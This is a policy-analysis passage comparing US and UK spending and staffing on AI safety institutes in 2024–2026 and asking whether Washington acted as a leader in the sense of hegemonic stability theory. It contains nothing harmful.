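The US AISI's consortium is easier to separate from its staff. By June 2024 it had more than 280 member organisations, according to NIST (2024), including universities, civil society groups, AI companies, and health care and finance firms. Each was supposed to contribute to at least one of nine areas, such as methods for red teaming or places to run tests. Task forces on biosecurity and safeguards had started by the end of July, and members met that December.

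The consortium members' employees still worked for the members, some of which were companies whose models the institute planned to test. Engineers at those companies could help improve a testing method but could hardly test their own employers' products independently. The consortium also needed time from the institute's dozen employees, and it had more than twenty member organisations for each of them.

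### The 44 positions NIST wanted

The $47.7 million that NIST requested for fiscal year 2025 would have added 44 permanent full-time positions for AI work to a base of 28, but Congress did not grant it. The 28 positions covered AI work across NIST's laboratories, which had 2,552 positions in all. Neither the 28 nor the planned total of 72 is a headcount for the US AISI.

NIST counted the 44 positions as 33 FTE in the first year because it applied a 25% "lapse", an allowance for the time new posts stand empty while an agency recruits.

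| Job | Positions | Listed annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | 14 | $99,097 to $163,796 |
| IT specialist | 12 | $99,097 to $163,796 |
| Social scientist | 10 | $99,097 to $163,796 |
| Programme manager | 4 | $139,251 |
| Administrative and technical support | 4 | $75,251 |

The list has ten social scientists but no biologists or chemists, although the institute planned to test whether models could help people make biological and chemical weapons. NIST employs scientists in both fields and could have used them or hired contractors. But even with all 44 positions, the institute would probably have kept relying on other agencies' expertise for its most sensitive tests.

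The AI request came to about $1.1 million per new position, with more than half of the money meant for outside researchers and contractors. NIST's request for quantum science that year was about $340,000 for each of its 41 positions. If Congress had granted the AI money, American testing could have grown much more than staffing.

### Pay

The highest listed salary was $163,796, for 12 of the 44 positions, and the average was about $128,300. NIST used one salary per grade regardless of the job, so these are planning figures rather than actual offers.

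AI companies paid much more. The interviewer at CSIS suggested that Kelly's recruits could be making "a gazillion dollars" in the private sector, and Kelly agreed and praised their patriotism. Two years later, according to FedScoop, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre should bring in talented people for "tours of duty". Such short terms would suit people who can accept lower pay for a year or two but not for a whole career. However, all 44 positions in the 2025 request were permanent.

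Britain had the same problem. Leung took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI for the UK AISI in October 2023, according to TIME (2024), and thought the chance to influence how governments deal with AI was worth it. This suggests that both governments relied on people willing to earn less to do the work, though one person's move cannot show which government paid better.

A larger budget alone would not have solved this, because federal pay grades probably limited what NIST could offer more than the size of its request did. Doubling the pay of the 12 best-paid positions would have cost about $2 million a year before benefits, or 4% of the $47.7 million requested.

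### Staff at the other institutes

The EU expected to have the largest safety team of the new bodies. Officials told CSIS that the EU AI Office's safety unit would probably have about 50 staff. They would also support the enforcement of EU law.

| Body | Date | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | October 2024 | around a dozen | Araujo and colleagues' estimate |
| Established institutes | autumn 2024 | 20–30 each | CSIS's estimate, mostly technical staff |
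| UK AISI | 2024 | about 30 | technical staff only |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | autumn 2024 | about 50 | planned |
| Institutes of Japan, Singapore and South Korea | autumn 2024 | no total | still hiring |
| Canada's institute | autumn 2024 | no total | announced |
| UK institute | 2026 | over 100 | technical staff only |

The UK AISI has grown most. It now reports over 100 technical staff, more than three times its 2024 number, and says it is still expanding quickly. Ministers' promise of multi-year funding probably helped it hire.

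The American centre's British counterpart had more than three times as many staff in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer. If the British total were 100, the American centre would have had at most 33 people, but it may have had more, because the British total includes non-technical staff and must be above 100. Transformer also put British funding at almost six times the American level, counting part of the American centre's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Britain could therefore have had up to about twice as much money per employee to spend on things like outside research and higher pay.

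### What a small staff limits

A team of a dozen can run good tests, but not many at once. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks requires different specialists than testing whether it can help with biological weapons. To get results before a model's release, an institute needs all of those specialists to be free when the company has the model ready. When two companies finish new models in the same month, a small institute has to choose between them or do less on each.

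Kelly wanted the US AISI to do research and write guidance as well as test models, with each kind of work improving the others. Its July 2024 draft guidance on misuse had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and staff then had 45 days of public comments to review. CSIS warned that international cooperation also takes staff time, and advised the new network of institutes to do a few specific projects well.

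In one such project, the American and British institutes jointly tested two new models in late 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* lists these as their first joint evaluations. The two governments had agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would collaborate closely.

Each institute had something to offer the other. All the leading developers had promised to work with the American institute on tests, according to Kelly, and it could ask other federal agencies for specialist knowledge. The British institute had an established technical team, experience from its own published tests, and the Inspect software. A partner also gave the small American team a second opinion. Governments had not yet agreed on how to test a model, so a result that two institutes reached separately was more convincing than one from either alone.

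Joint testing saves less work than it might seem to, because two institutes duplicate effort when they test the same model for the same dangers. Both governments took part, but they may not have supplied the same number of staff or hours.

By 2026 the British institute's work was more visible than the American centre's. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This fits the difference in staff, but size may not be the main reason. The Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and an institute can report weaknesses to a company privately.

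### The American staff since 2024

Kelly announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving, and the institute's staff did not go to the AI summit in Paris that month. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people who were still on probation, about 15% of its employees. Probation usually lasts a year in the US government. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new.

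Axios was reporting a plan when it described the institute as "gutted". Longterm Wiki mentions 73 layoffs before the institute became CAISI in June 2025. That is more than twice the highest estimate of the institute's staff in 2024, so the figure probably includes layoffs elsewhere in NIST. The institute survived. In the summer of 2026 Christiano was still head of AI safety, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models and doing research.

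Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while still running the rest of the agency. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the centre still had none.

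These changes affect allies as well as staff. To plan a joint test, a foreign institute needs someone who can commit people months ahead, which is hard for an acting head who also has a whole agency to run. The halt to publication is probably a bigger loss, because allies can use an American test only if they learn the result.

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials, a tenth of a staff of 30, to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the report relayed by Reuters. Supporters of closer ties to the White House told ABC News that these could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared political interference in its findings.

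## Who paid for joint work, and what Washington spent elsewhere

The national institutes' own budgets leave out much of the cost of cooperation, which includes meetings, shared research and the staff who keep ten governments in touch. US agencies outside NIST could also test AI models or fund safety research, so the US AISI's budget may understate the American effort.

### The meetings

The Bletchley summit cost DSIT £27.7 million, or about $36 million at CSIS's exchange rate. That is more than three times what Congress let NIST spend on the US AISI in 2024. The figure covers only DSIT's spending, so the total was higher if other departments or the police also had expenses.

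A summit is a poor substitute for a year of testing, and Britain's money partly bought the prestige of being the host, who chooses the guests and shapes the agenda. In Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, that is a private benefit, as is influence with AI companies. But the summit also produced things other countries could use, including an agreement by 30 nations to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI.

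Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second summit, in May 2024. It was smaller than Bletchley, and the national leaders met by video, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Only the ministers' meeting the next day was in person, hosted by the Korean science ministry and DSIT. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* adds that the Korean government ran a separate AI forum at the same site that day. There seems to be no public figure for what either government paid, but holding the leaders' session by video probably made Seoul much cheaper than Bletchley.

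In November 2024, the Commerce and State departments hosted the International Network's first meeting, in San Francisco. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* describes a two-day "technical working meeting" of government specialists, AI developers, academics and civil society groups. It probably cost far less than Bletchley because no heads of government needed security and hospitality.

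Britain held its own conference in San Francisco that week, mainly for staff of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for handling severe risks from their models. DSIT expected guests to cover their own expenses. It would consider helping individual researchers who could not otherwise come, but ruled out help for company employees.

### The shared report

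Britain also paid for the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how developers can reduce them. According to DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, and the UK AISI hosted the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

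The outside contracts were small. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) records a £200,000 contract with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, for the interim and full reports. For the next edition, the UK AISI needed an organisation to find, hire and pay the technical writers, along with designers, proofreaders and other support staff, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). In May 2025 DSIT awarded Mila a £720,000 contract for this work, running until March 2026.

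The two contracts total £920,000, or about $1.2 million, 3% of what DSIT spent on Bletchley. This total excludes the secretariat's British staff. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names eight people from the UK institute and five from Mila. If the eight worked on the report full time and cost £90,000 each, they would add £720,000 a year, though some may have had other duties.

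The contracts also leave out most of the experts' time. About 100 people contributed to the first report, and £200,000 divided among them would be only £2,000 each, so their universities and other employers probably bore much of the cost. The November 2025 update names academics at Stanford and the University of Maryland, so American institutions contributed some staff time, but that time counts as federal spending only if a federal grant paid for it.

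Few things in AI safety are as close to a pure public good as this report. Anyone can read it for free, including governments that gave nothing, and DSIT published the summary of the first edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Britain supplied it, although hegemonic stability theory predicts that the largest state will supply such goods. Almost any government could have afforded it, so this is better evidence of who took the initiative than of who could bear a large expense. Britain also agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a permanent home for it.

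### A network without a budget

The International Network had no secretariat or dedicated funding when its members prepared to meet in San Francisco. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, described it as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right. The British and American institutes organised meetings and passed on information at their own governments' expense, with help from other agencies such as the State Department. The UK AISI, which had the most money, played "a central supporting role across projects".

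The founding members' *Mission Statement* (2024) for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes calls the network a "forum" and sets priorities for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It does not mention a budget, staff or membership fees.

The network had no common fund, so its members contributed staff time. Specialists from three of the ten members, the American, British and Singaporean institutes, led the first joint test before the meeting. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and tested it for general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and they found that small differences in method could change the results, a lesson the other members could also use.

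Researchers had suggested ways to share the burden more evenly. Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat with permanent staff from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three places that would rotate among other members. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later follow a formula based on factors such as GDP. *Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, compared three kinds of secretariat: one that moved between countries, one that stayed in one country, and one inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. Under the third, members could contribute in proportion to GDP, but procedures could be slow.

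A GDP formula would have made the American share predictable, and also the largest, since the United States has the largest economy in the group. Under the informal arrangement, each government decided how much work to take on. That suited a short project but left the network dependent on whichever institutes had staff to spare.

### The $11 million for research on synthetic content

At San Francisco the network announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI. The research would cover ways to show where content came from, how well those methods resist tampering, and how to stop models from producing material such as sexual images of children. Three governments and three private funders made the pledges that NIST listed:

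| Funder | First year, millions of US dollars | Whole pledge, millions of US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| South Korea | 1.80 | 7.20 over four years |
| Australia's national science agency | 1.42 | 1.42 a year, no end date |
| Knight Foundation | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| AI Safety Fund | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 11.27 | 16.67 with one year from Australia |

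The first column shows funders without a stated schedule as paying everything in one year. It adds up to $11.27 million, so the announced total must include only one year of South Korea's money. With all four years, the pledges come to $16.67 million.

The United States gave the most per year, as the software trade association SIIA (2024) noted. The US contribution of $3.8 million was 54% of what the three governments pledged for the first year. But South Korea's full pledge was almost twice as large, and Australia's total would also exceed the US amount if Australia kept paying for three years. USAID had committed money only for that fiscal year.

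The American pledge also covered more than research on synthetic content, its headline purpose. USAID planned to spend the money on training, research and the use of "safe and responsible AI" in its partner countries. If less than $1.8 million of it (47%) went to research on synthetic content, South Korea gave more to that research even in the first year.

The pledge's broader purpose still counts in its favour as a test of international leadership. USAID intended the money for other countries, while South Korea was funding research through its own institute's programme. Foreign researchers could use South Korea's published findings, but the American money would have gone more directly to people abroad.

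The private funders supplied $4.25 million of the $11.27 million, or 38%. The Knight Foundation alone gave more than South Korea did in the first year. An American official could reasonably take some credit for bringing the funders together, but not for providing the money.

### The American pledge and the American chair

USAID had about two months to start spending before President Trump took office and suspended foreign aid. On 26 February 2025 the State Department announced it had terminated 5,800 USAID awards and 4,100 of its own grants, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Trump Administration Guts Foreign Aid* (2025). Two weeks later Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes and would run the remaining 1,000 or so through the State Department.

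Several AI projects were among the losses. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reported the end of one project to detect tuberculosis from cough sounds and another to warn of famine early. The government also cancelled work with Mozilla on teaching responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries, which put $1.8 million of federal money at risk. When Bloomberg Law asked what had survived, a State Department spokesperson did not say whether any of it involved AI.

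The fate of the $3.8 million is unknown. USAID said it was "designating" the money, which could mean setting aside new funds or labeling projects already under way. If the money was new, USAID had only two months to choose recipients and sign agreements, but if it was for existing projects, some may have been spent before the cuts. It is safest to count the sum as a pledge and leave it out of any total for American spending.

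The network survived, and its directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a major machine learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed the United States among those present, and Mark Latonero, who had joined the US AISI in 2024 to run its international work, was in the group photograph. Kenya was not on the list. Adan and colleagues had suggested that a common fund could help members who could not afford to take part, but Kenya may have been absent for another reason.

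The United States became the network's first chair in San Francisco. When Britain became coordinator in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* did not mention the American chair, so it is unclear whether Washington gave up the post, lost it, or held it only until members replaced the chair with a coordinator.

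The United States was still a member of the network in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul meetings all took place alongside large AI conferences, which probably kept costs down because many of the specialists would have travelled there anyway.

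### What other American agencies could add

One partial defense of the American record is that Britain put most of its government's AI testing into one body, while the United States spread its own across many. The Energy Department has nuclear weapons experts, classified facilities and some of the world's largest supercomputers, and a budget for the US AISI would not include them.

The largest figures for this other work come from President Biden's request for fiscal year 2025. In a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, in *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, picked out three items:

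- $455 million for the Energy Department, for AI, cybersecurity and the resilience of the energy sector
- $223 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls
- $65 million for the Commerce Department's work on AI, including the US AISI

These add up to $743 million, but that is not a figure for AI safety. The Commerce item overlaps with NIST's own request, so adding the two would count some of the money twice. The other two items cover far more than testing models. (The White House also proposed over $3 billion for developing, testing and using AI across the government, which is broader still.)

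All three amounts are also requests, and that year's stopgap law generally continued earlier funding levels instead. The agencies could still do some of this work with existing money, but the requests don't show how much they spent.

#### Energy

The Energy Department wanted its $455 million to add computing power, train researchers, and provide testbeds for building AI models for energy, national security and climate work. It also wanted tools to test whether a model could produce information that would help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. These tools are the part of the request most like an AI safety institute's work, but the White House's summary gave no separate figure for them.

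About 2% of the Energy Department's request would have equalled the $10 million that the US AISI could spend from its appropriation. To match CSIS's estimate of $65 million a year for the UK AISI, the United States would have needed another $55 million of comparable work, or 12% of the Energy request. The department could plausibly have planned to spend that much on testing. But this is weak evidence that the United States closed the gap, because it relies on a plausible share of a request, while the gap is based partly on actual budgets. The British figure also leaves out help from Britain's own security agencies.

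Allies would have received only part of the benefit, because the details of weapons tests are often secret and Washington can withhold the findings. But if the department warned a company and the company fixed its model before release, users everywhere would get the safer version, so the fix is much closer to a public good than the findings are.

#### Export controls

The $223 million was for the whole export control bureau. The administration wanted more enforcement at home and abroad, better ways to identify technologies that needed controls, and more regional experts to work with allies. AI chips were an important part of this, but not the only part.

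Kraprayoon and colleagues counted the bureau as relevant to responsible AI because keeping advanced chips from China could limit its ability to build dangerous military systems. On that argument, the spending could count as a contribution to global safety. But the controls also protect an American lead over a rival, and they work by withholding a good from other countries. That fits the coercive version of hegemonic stability theory better than Kindleberger's, so the $223 million does not belong in a comparison with the cost of testing models.

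#### Science grants and shared computing

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research at American universities, including work on AI safety. Its grants belong in a full count of the American effort and are probably more useful to other countries than the classified work, because academics normally publish their results. Biden's 2025 request also included money for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to shared computers and data.

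As with Britain's national AI computers, only the safety share of either programme would be comparable with an institute's budget, and measuring that share would require going through individual grants and computing allocations. These programmes are a reason to treat the US AISI's budget as a minimum for American spending on AI safety, but until someone does that work, we don't know how far the true figure exceeded it.

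#### The national security taskforce

At the San Francisco meeting, the United States also announced Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce that the US AISI would lead. SIIA lists the other members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce would test models in areas such as nuclear and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military uses.

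NIST announced no budget for TRAINS. The taskforce's member agencies would presumably contribute people and equipment, which could have helped the US AISI a great deal. One full-time specialist from each of the ten laboratories would nearly have doubled the institute's staff of about a dozen. But the announcement named only the participating agencies, not how many people they would send, and the taskforce began only two months before the change of president.

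The taskforce's aims were also national. NIST wrote of maintaining American leadership in AI and keeping adversaries from misusing American technology. Like the Energy Department's tests, the taskforce could indirectly make models safer for everyone, but no foreign government was a member.

#### The State Department

The State Department's support for the network was mostly organisational, and the cost of its diplomats' time does not appear in NIST's budget. A full count would also have to include any State Department grants for AI work abroad, after checking which ones survived the terminations of February 2025.

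This diplomacy also served American interests. CSIS argued in 2024 that the United States should lead the network because leading would let it shape safety practices that mostly affected American companies. Leading would also give Washington a direct line to the EU AI Office while it drew up its codes of practice. An American official who persuaded ten governments to test models in similar ways would have helped the allies avoid duplicate work and spared American developers several different sets of demands.

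### What American companies supplied

The US AISI could not have tested unreleased models without the companies that made them. CSIS reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2024 that the company was working with the institute on early access to OpenAI's next major model. American companies also helped foreign institutes. According to *Safer together*, Anthropic worked with Singapore's government and a Singaporean foundation to find models' weaknesses by attacking them in different languages and cultural settings.

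Access is valuable but hard to price. Providing it takes engineers' time and computing power, and the company risks a leak or a delay to its product. The tester still has to pay for the specialists who run the test.

Companies also gave money through the AI Safety Fund, a nonprofit supported by both leading AI developers and philanthropic partners, so the $1 million it pledged did not come entirely from companies. The pledge was for research on synthetic content, with a focus on safeguards that reduce risks from model outputs. Members of the US AISI's consortium also gave staff time.

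None of this is American government spending. Congress did not appropriate it, no official could direct it, and a company could stop contributing without a vote or a public hearing. Counting it as a national contribution would also obscure who bears the cost of order, since the companies had their own reasons to help. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that urged Congress to write the institute into law. CSIS thought a developer might one day advertise good results from an institute's tests, as carmakers do with crash ratings.

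Washington had some influence over these private contributions. Adan and colleagues thought that companies shared information with the American and British governments partly because they operated in those countries and could be pressured there. The network as a whole could not pressure them in this way. This information gave the United States something to offer its allies that did not appear in any budget, but it could not freely share what it learned. Companies might become less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew that the results would go to ten governments.

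## Did Washington bear the costs expected of a leader?

A common claim is that Britain outspent the United States by more than ten to one. Kraprayoon and colleagues made this claim in 2024, comparing Britain's initial £100 million ($126 million) with the $10 million for the US AISI. They argued that the United States was falling behind its allies in testing expertise and needed a larger budget to catch up.

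Their arithmetic is right, but the British sum probably covered two years and paid for some work unrelated to safety. The table gives several fairer comparisons.

| Comparison | Britain | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sums announced | $126m | $10m | 12.6 to 1 |
| One year, without the technology fund | $65m | $10m | 6.5 to 1 |
| One year, with the whole technology fund award | $65m | $20m | 3.3 to 1 |
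| April 2023 to March 2025 | $126m | $15m to $25m | 5.0 to 8.4 to 1 |
| One year, per $1 million of GDP | $18 | $0.34 to $0.69 | 26 to 52 to 1 |

The 3.3 to 1 ratio makes the United States look better than it should, because it includes a one-off $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund that NIST probably has to repay at least in part. The fourth row counts $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and half of the $10 million for fiscal year 2025, and shows the result with and without the award.

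The last row uses 2024 GDP at market exchange rates, about $29 trillion for the United States and $3.6 trillion for Britain. The American economy was about eight times as large, so Britain's lead of 6.5 to 1 in dollars becomes 52 to 1 relative to GDP.

### Who paid the most

The United States did not pay more than anyone else, which is the easiest standard for a leader to meet. The British figure is uncertain because CSIS got it from unnamed sources. But the UK AISI's budget would have to have been under $20 million, or about £15 million, for the United States to have paid more, and DSIT later budgeted at least £60 million a year for the institute.

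Other contributions do not change this conclusion much. Britain probably had more people testing models than the United States did, and it paid for the Bletchley summit and ran the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The United States made the largest first-year pledge at the San Francisco meeting, $3.8 million, but it is unclear whether USAID ever paid it.

American spending outside the institute could matter more. NIST put its existing AI work at $35.0 million a year. Adding the institute's $10 million and the whole technology fund award brings the total to $55 million. That is still less than the UK AISI's $65 million, even though the American total includes all of NIST's AI work.

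The White House requested $455 million for the Energy Department, which could plausibly have supplied the missing $10 million. But a count that includes the department would also have to include Britain's security agencies. The United States therefore very probably did not pay the most, though unpublished spending leaves some doubt.

### Did it pay more than its share?

Kindleberger's standard is stricter because it requires a leader to pay more than its proportional share. The result depends on which countries are in the group, so the table covers four possible groups. It uses the annual budgets estimated earlier: $65 million for Britain, $7 million each for Canada and Singapore, and $10 million for the EU.

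| Group | US share of GDP | US share of spending | US spending needed to match its GDP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 89% | 13% to 24% | $520m |
| Plus Canada and Singapore | 82% | 11% to 20% | $360m |
| Plus the EU | 53% | 10% to 18% | $100m |
| All members of the International Network | 46% | 10% to 18% | $77m |

The lower figure in each range is based on $10 million of American money and the higher one on $20 million. The last row assumes that Japan, South Korea, Australia and Kenya spent nothing, which makes the American share look larger than it was. Even so, the US share of spending was less than half its share of GDP in every version.

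The required amount drops sharply when the EU joins, because the EU has a $19 trillion economy and a small estimated budget for this work. If the EU AI Office spent its whole €46.5 million in one year, the amount in the last row would rise from $77 million to about $112 million.

Counting spending by other American agencies would not close the gap with Britain. Even if Congress had granted the Energy Department's full $455 million request and the department had spent it all on testing models, the American total would have been $475 million, short of the $520 million that comparison requires. In the comparison with the network as a whole, another $57 million would have been enough, or about 13% of the Energy request. Other agencies may have spent that much, but no published figure confirms it, and similar spending by the other members would also count.

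The comparison with Britain is the most reliable of the four because the two institutes did similar work. By that comparison, the United States would have paid its proportional share only if the UK AISI's budget had been about $2.5 million or less.

### Early and steady money

Other governments paid before the United States did. Britain announced its £100 million in April 2023, and Congress authorized the first American money in March 2024, more than ten months later. Singapore had funded its centre in 2022, though for broader work. Vice President Harris announced the US AISI a day before Britain announced its institute, but Britain's taskforce already had money and staff.

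British funding was also meant to last longer. Ministers promised to maintain it until the end of the decade, and the next government largely kept the promise. The US AISI was allowed to spend up to $10 million for one year, out of a laboratory budget that Congress had just cut.

American funding turned out to be steadier than this suggests. Congress again allowed up to $10 million in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, despite a change of president and a new name for the institute. That was steady enough to plan a small programme around, but nobody could count on it in 2024.

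Kindleberger also expected a leader to step in when others cut back. No other government is known to have cut its institute's funding in 2023 or 2024, so this part of the prediction cannot be tested for those years.

### Did Washington get others to pay?

In the coercive version of the theory, a leader can pay little itself if it makes its followers pay. But the main allied budgets came too early for Washington to have made its allies pay. CSIS credits Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo with launching the network in May 2024, and by then Singapore, Britain and Canada had all announced their funding.

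Countries seem to have set up institutes for their own reasons. CFG attributes the spread of institutes to each country's wish to shape AI governance according to its own vision. That is nearly the opposite of coercion, since governments competing for influence will spend without anyone pressing them.

The most likely example of American pressure is the San Francisco meeting, where South Korea and Australia pledged money for research. The United States hosted the meeting and may have encouraged both pledges, but no public evidence shows that it offered either government anything in return or threatened to withhold anything. Diplomats could have done so privately, so the prediction lacks support but is not disproved. In public, Washington brought governments together, which is the less demanding kind of leadership that Keohane described.

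### What the president wanted and what the country paid

President Biden had wanted to spend far more. If Congress had granted his request for fiscal year 2025, NIST would have had $82.7 million for AI, about 10% more than the UK AISI's budget. The UK AISI's budget averaged about £58 million, or $75 million, over the two British fiscal years that each overlapped with half of the American one.

This still compares a whole agency's AI work with one institute. If the US AISI had received the entire $47.7 million increase on top of its $10 million, its $57.7 million total would still have been less than its British counterpart's funding. The request would have brought the two countries roughly level in dollars but left the United States far below its proportional share, compared with Britain alone.

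Whether the request should count depends on whether the theory is about a government's capacity or its wishes. If it is about capacity, the United States could clearly have led, since the requested AI increase came to $1.64 for every million dollars of GDP. In 2024 Congress gave NIST more than six times that increase, $303.0 million, to pass on to lawmakers' local projects. If the theory is about wishes, the Biden administration deserves considerable credit.

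Actual spending is a better test of leadership than budget requests. A failed request gives an ally no more safety testing than no request at all. If intent were enough, any government could pass by announcing that it planned to lead. Kindleberger likewise criticized the United States for failing to use its capacity to stabilize the world economy in the 1930s.

Still, the request helps explain the low spending. The American officials who claimed leadership abroad worked for the president, while Congress controlled the money. Theories that treat a state as one actor with one set of preferences don't account for this division. The low spending is good evidence of what the United States as a country was willing to pay, but much weaker evidence that the Biden administration hoped other countries would pay instead.

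Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, who wrote the CSIS report on the network, also thought future leadership should be earned through contributions to AI safety science. They wrote that a fixed leader could seem unfair and a rotating one could be ineffective, whereas rewarding contributions would encourage every member to invest more. They did credit the United States with "significant leadership" for launching one of the first institutes and starting the network, neither of which cost much.

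Britain supplied 60% to 66% of the network's estimated spending in 2024, against 10% to 18% for the United States, so it had the strongest claim to leadership if only money counted. Allen and Adamson also wanted to count time and expertise, which would have narrowed the gap but probably not closed it.

### Leading through companies

One defense of the American record is that Washington had little need to pay. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so foreign institutes needed their cooperation, and CSIS expected the network's practices to affect mainly American companies. The United States would therefore have been central to any agreement on testing even if its own institute had been very small.

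This explains American influence quite well, and Gilpin and Krasner would recognize that kind of power. But it makes the low spending harder to explain under Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, in which the member with the most at stake should pay the most. If testing standards mostly affect American companies, the United States has an unusually large stake in making them good.

Hosting the companies also did not give Washington sole access to what an institute needs. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that Britain has frontier AI companies too, and that the UK AISI produces much of its useful information itself, including research methods and standards. That advantage came from staff and experience, which cost money. The United States could get a role in international AI safety work because of its market, but the tests still needed funding.

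### Test results that governments can withhold

A more serious objection is that much of what an institute produces is not a public good. Thurnherr proposes deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the network by asking whether the information could include sensitive company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share it. A clear yes to either is a reason to withhold it, or perhaps tell only a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

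Of the 14 types of information that Thurnherr sorts this way, the institutes would share only five by default:

- lessons about running an institute
- standards for evaluations
- standards for managing risk
- testing software such as Inspect
- definitions of an AI incident

Another five, including detailed testing methods and the results of tests on models already in use, need case-by-case decisions. The institutes would withhold the remaining four from the network, including access to unreleased models and pre-release test results. Actual practice may differ from these proposals, but companies and security agencies have obvious reasons to want something similar.

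Olson and Zeckhauser's reasoning depends on small countries benefiting from whatever a large country buys. Small countries cannot benefit from a secret test result, which weakens the case for expecting the United States to pay more than its share. But private benefits should make spending more proportional to what each country gains, and American spending was far below even a proportional share when compared with Britain's. The United States, at eight times the size of Britain, would also have plenty of its own reasons to test models for weapons risks.

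Withholding results would also have given Washington something to trade, as the coercive version requires, but there is no sign that it asked an ally for money or staff in exchange for findings. The objection is therefore a reason not to hold the United States to Kindleberger's standard, but it does not make the coercive version fit any better.

### A small group around Britain

Snidal argued that a few states could supply a public good without a hegemon. Something like this may have happened with AI safety. Britain paid the most, specialists from Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the first joint test, and other members joined later work. In 2024 CFG expected the UK AISI to remain the network's leader because of its early start, funding and ability to attract talent.

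However, Snidal's small groups work because each member pays on condition that the others do, and the network had no such agreement. Britain set its budget before the network existed and supplied well over half of the money. This looks more like Olson and Zeckhauser's example in which one state values the good enough to buy most of it alone, except that Britain had only about 6% of the network's combined GDP.

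Britain may simply have cared more, partly because the institute and the summits brought it influence that its economy alone would not.

The network's estimated total in 2024 was also small, at about $99 million a year, counting all the known budgets and $10 million from the United States. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed authorizing $100 million a year for the American centre alone, then withdrew the proposal and acknowledged that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call. The comparison is rough, because testing is a bigger job in 2026 than it was in 2024 and Obernolte wanted a bigger budget. But it suggests that Britain and its partners kept the work going while supplying less of it than the members together might have wanted.

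### Small sums and a short period

Two years and $10 million may also be an unfair test of a theory of world order. Kindleberger was writing about open markets and lending on a scale that could steady the world economy. The outcome of the American AI request depended on a single stopgap law, and with slightly different timing the United States could have matched Britain in dollars.

The small sums do not excuse the United States. A leader might refuse to rescue foreign banks because it cannot afford to, but the United States could not say that about $47.7 million. If anything, AI testing was a chance to lead at little cost.

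The short period is a better objection. Scholars could not settle the theory with two centuries of evidence from trade and finance, so evidence from one institute in one country cannot refute it. The figures can show whether the United States acted as a leader in Kindleberger's sense, which is a narrower question, and two more years of evidence on it are now available.

### What allies did after Washington changed course

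The network did not struggle after the Trump administration turned away from the US institute's original mission, which suggests that it had not depended on American support. Members continued to meet and publish joint guidance, and the UK AISI's budget rose from an estimated £50 million in 2024–25 to £66 million in 2025–26.

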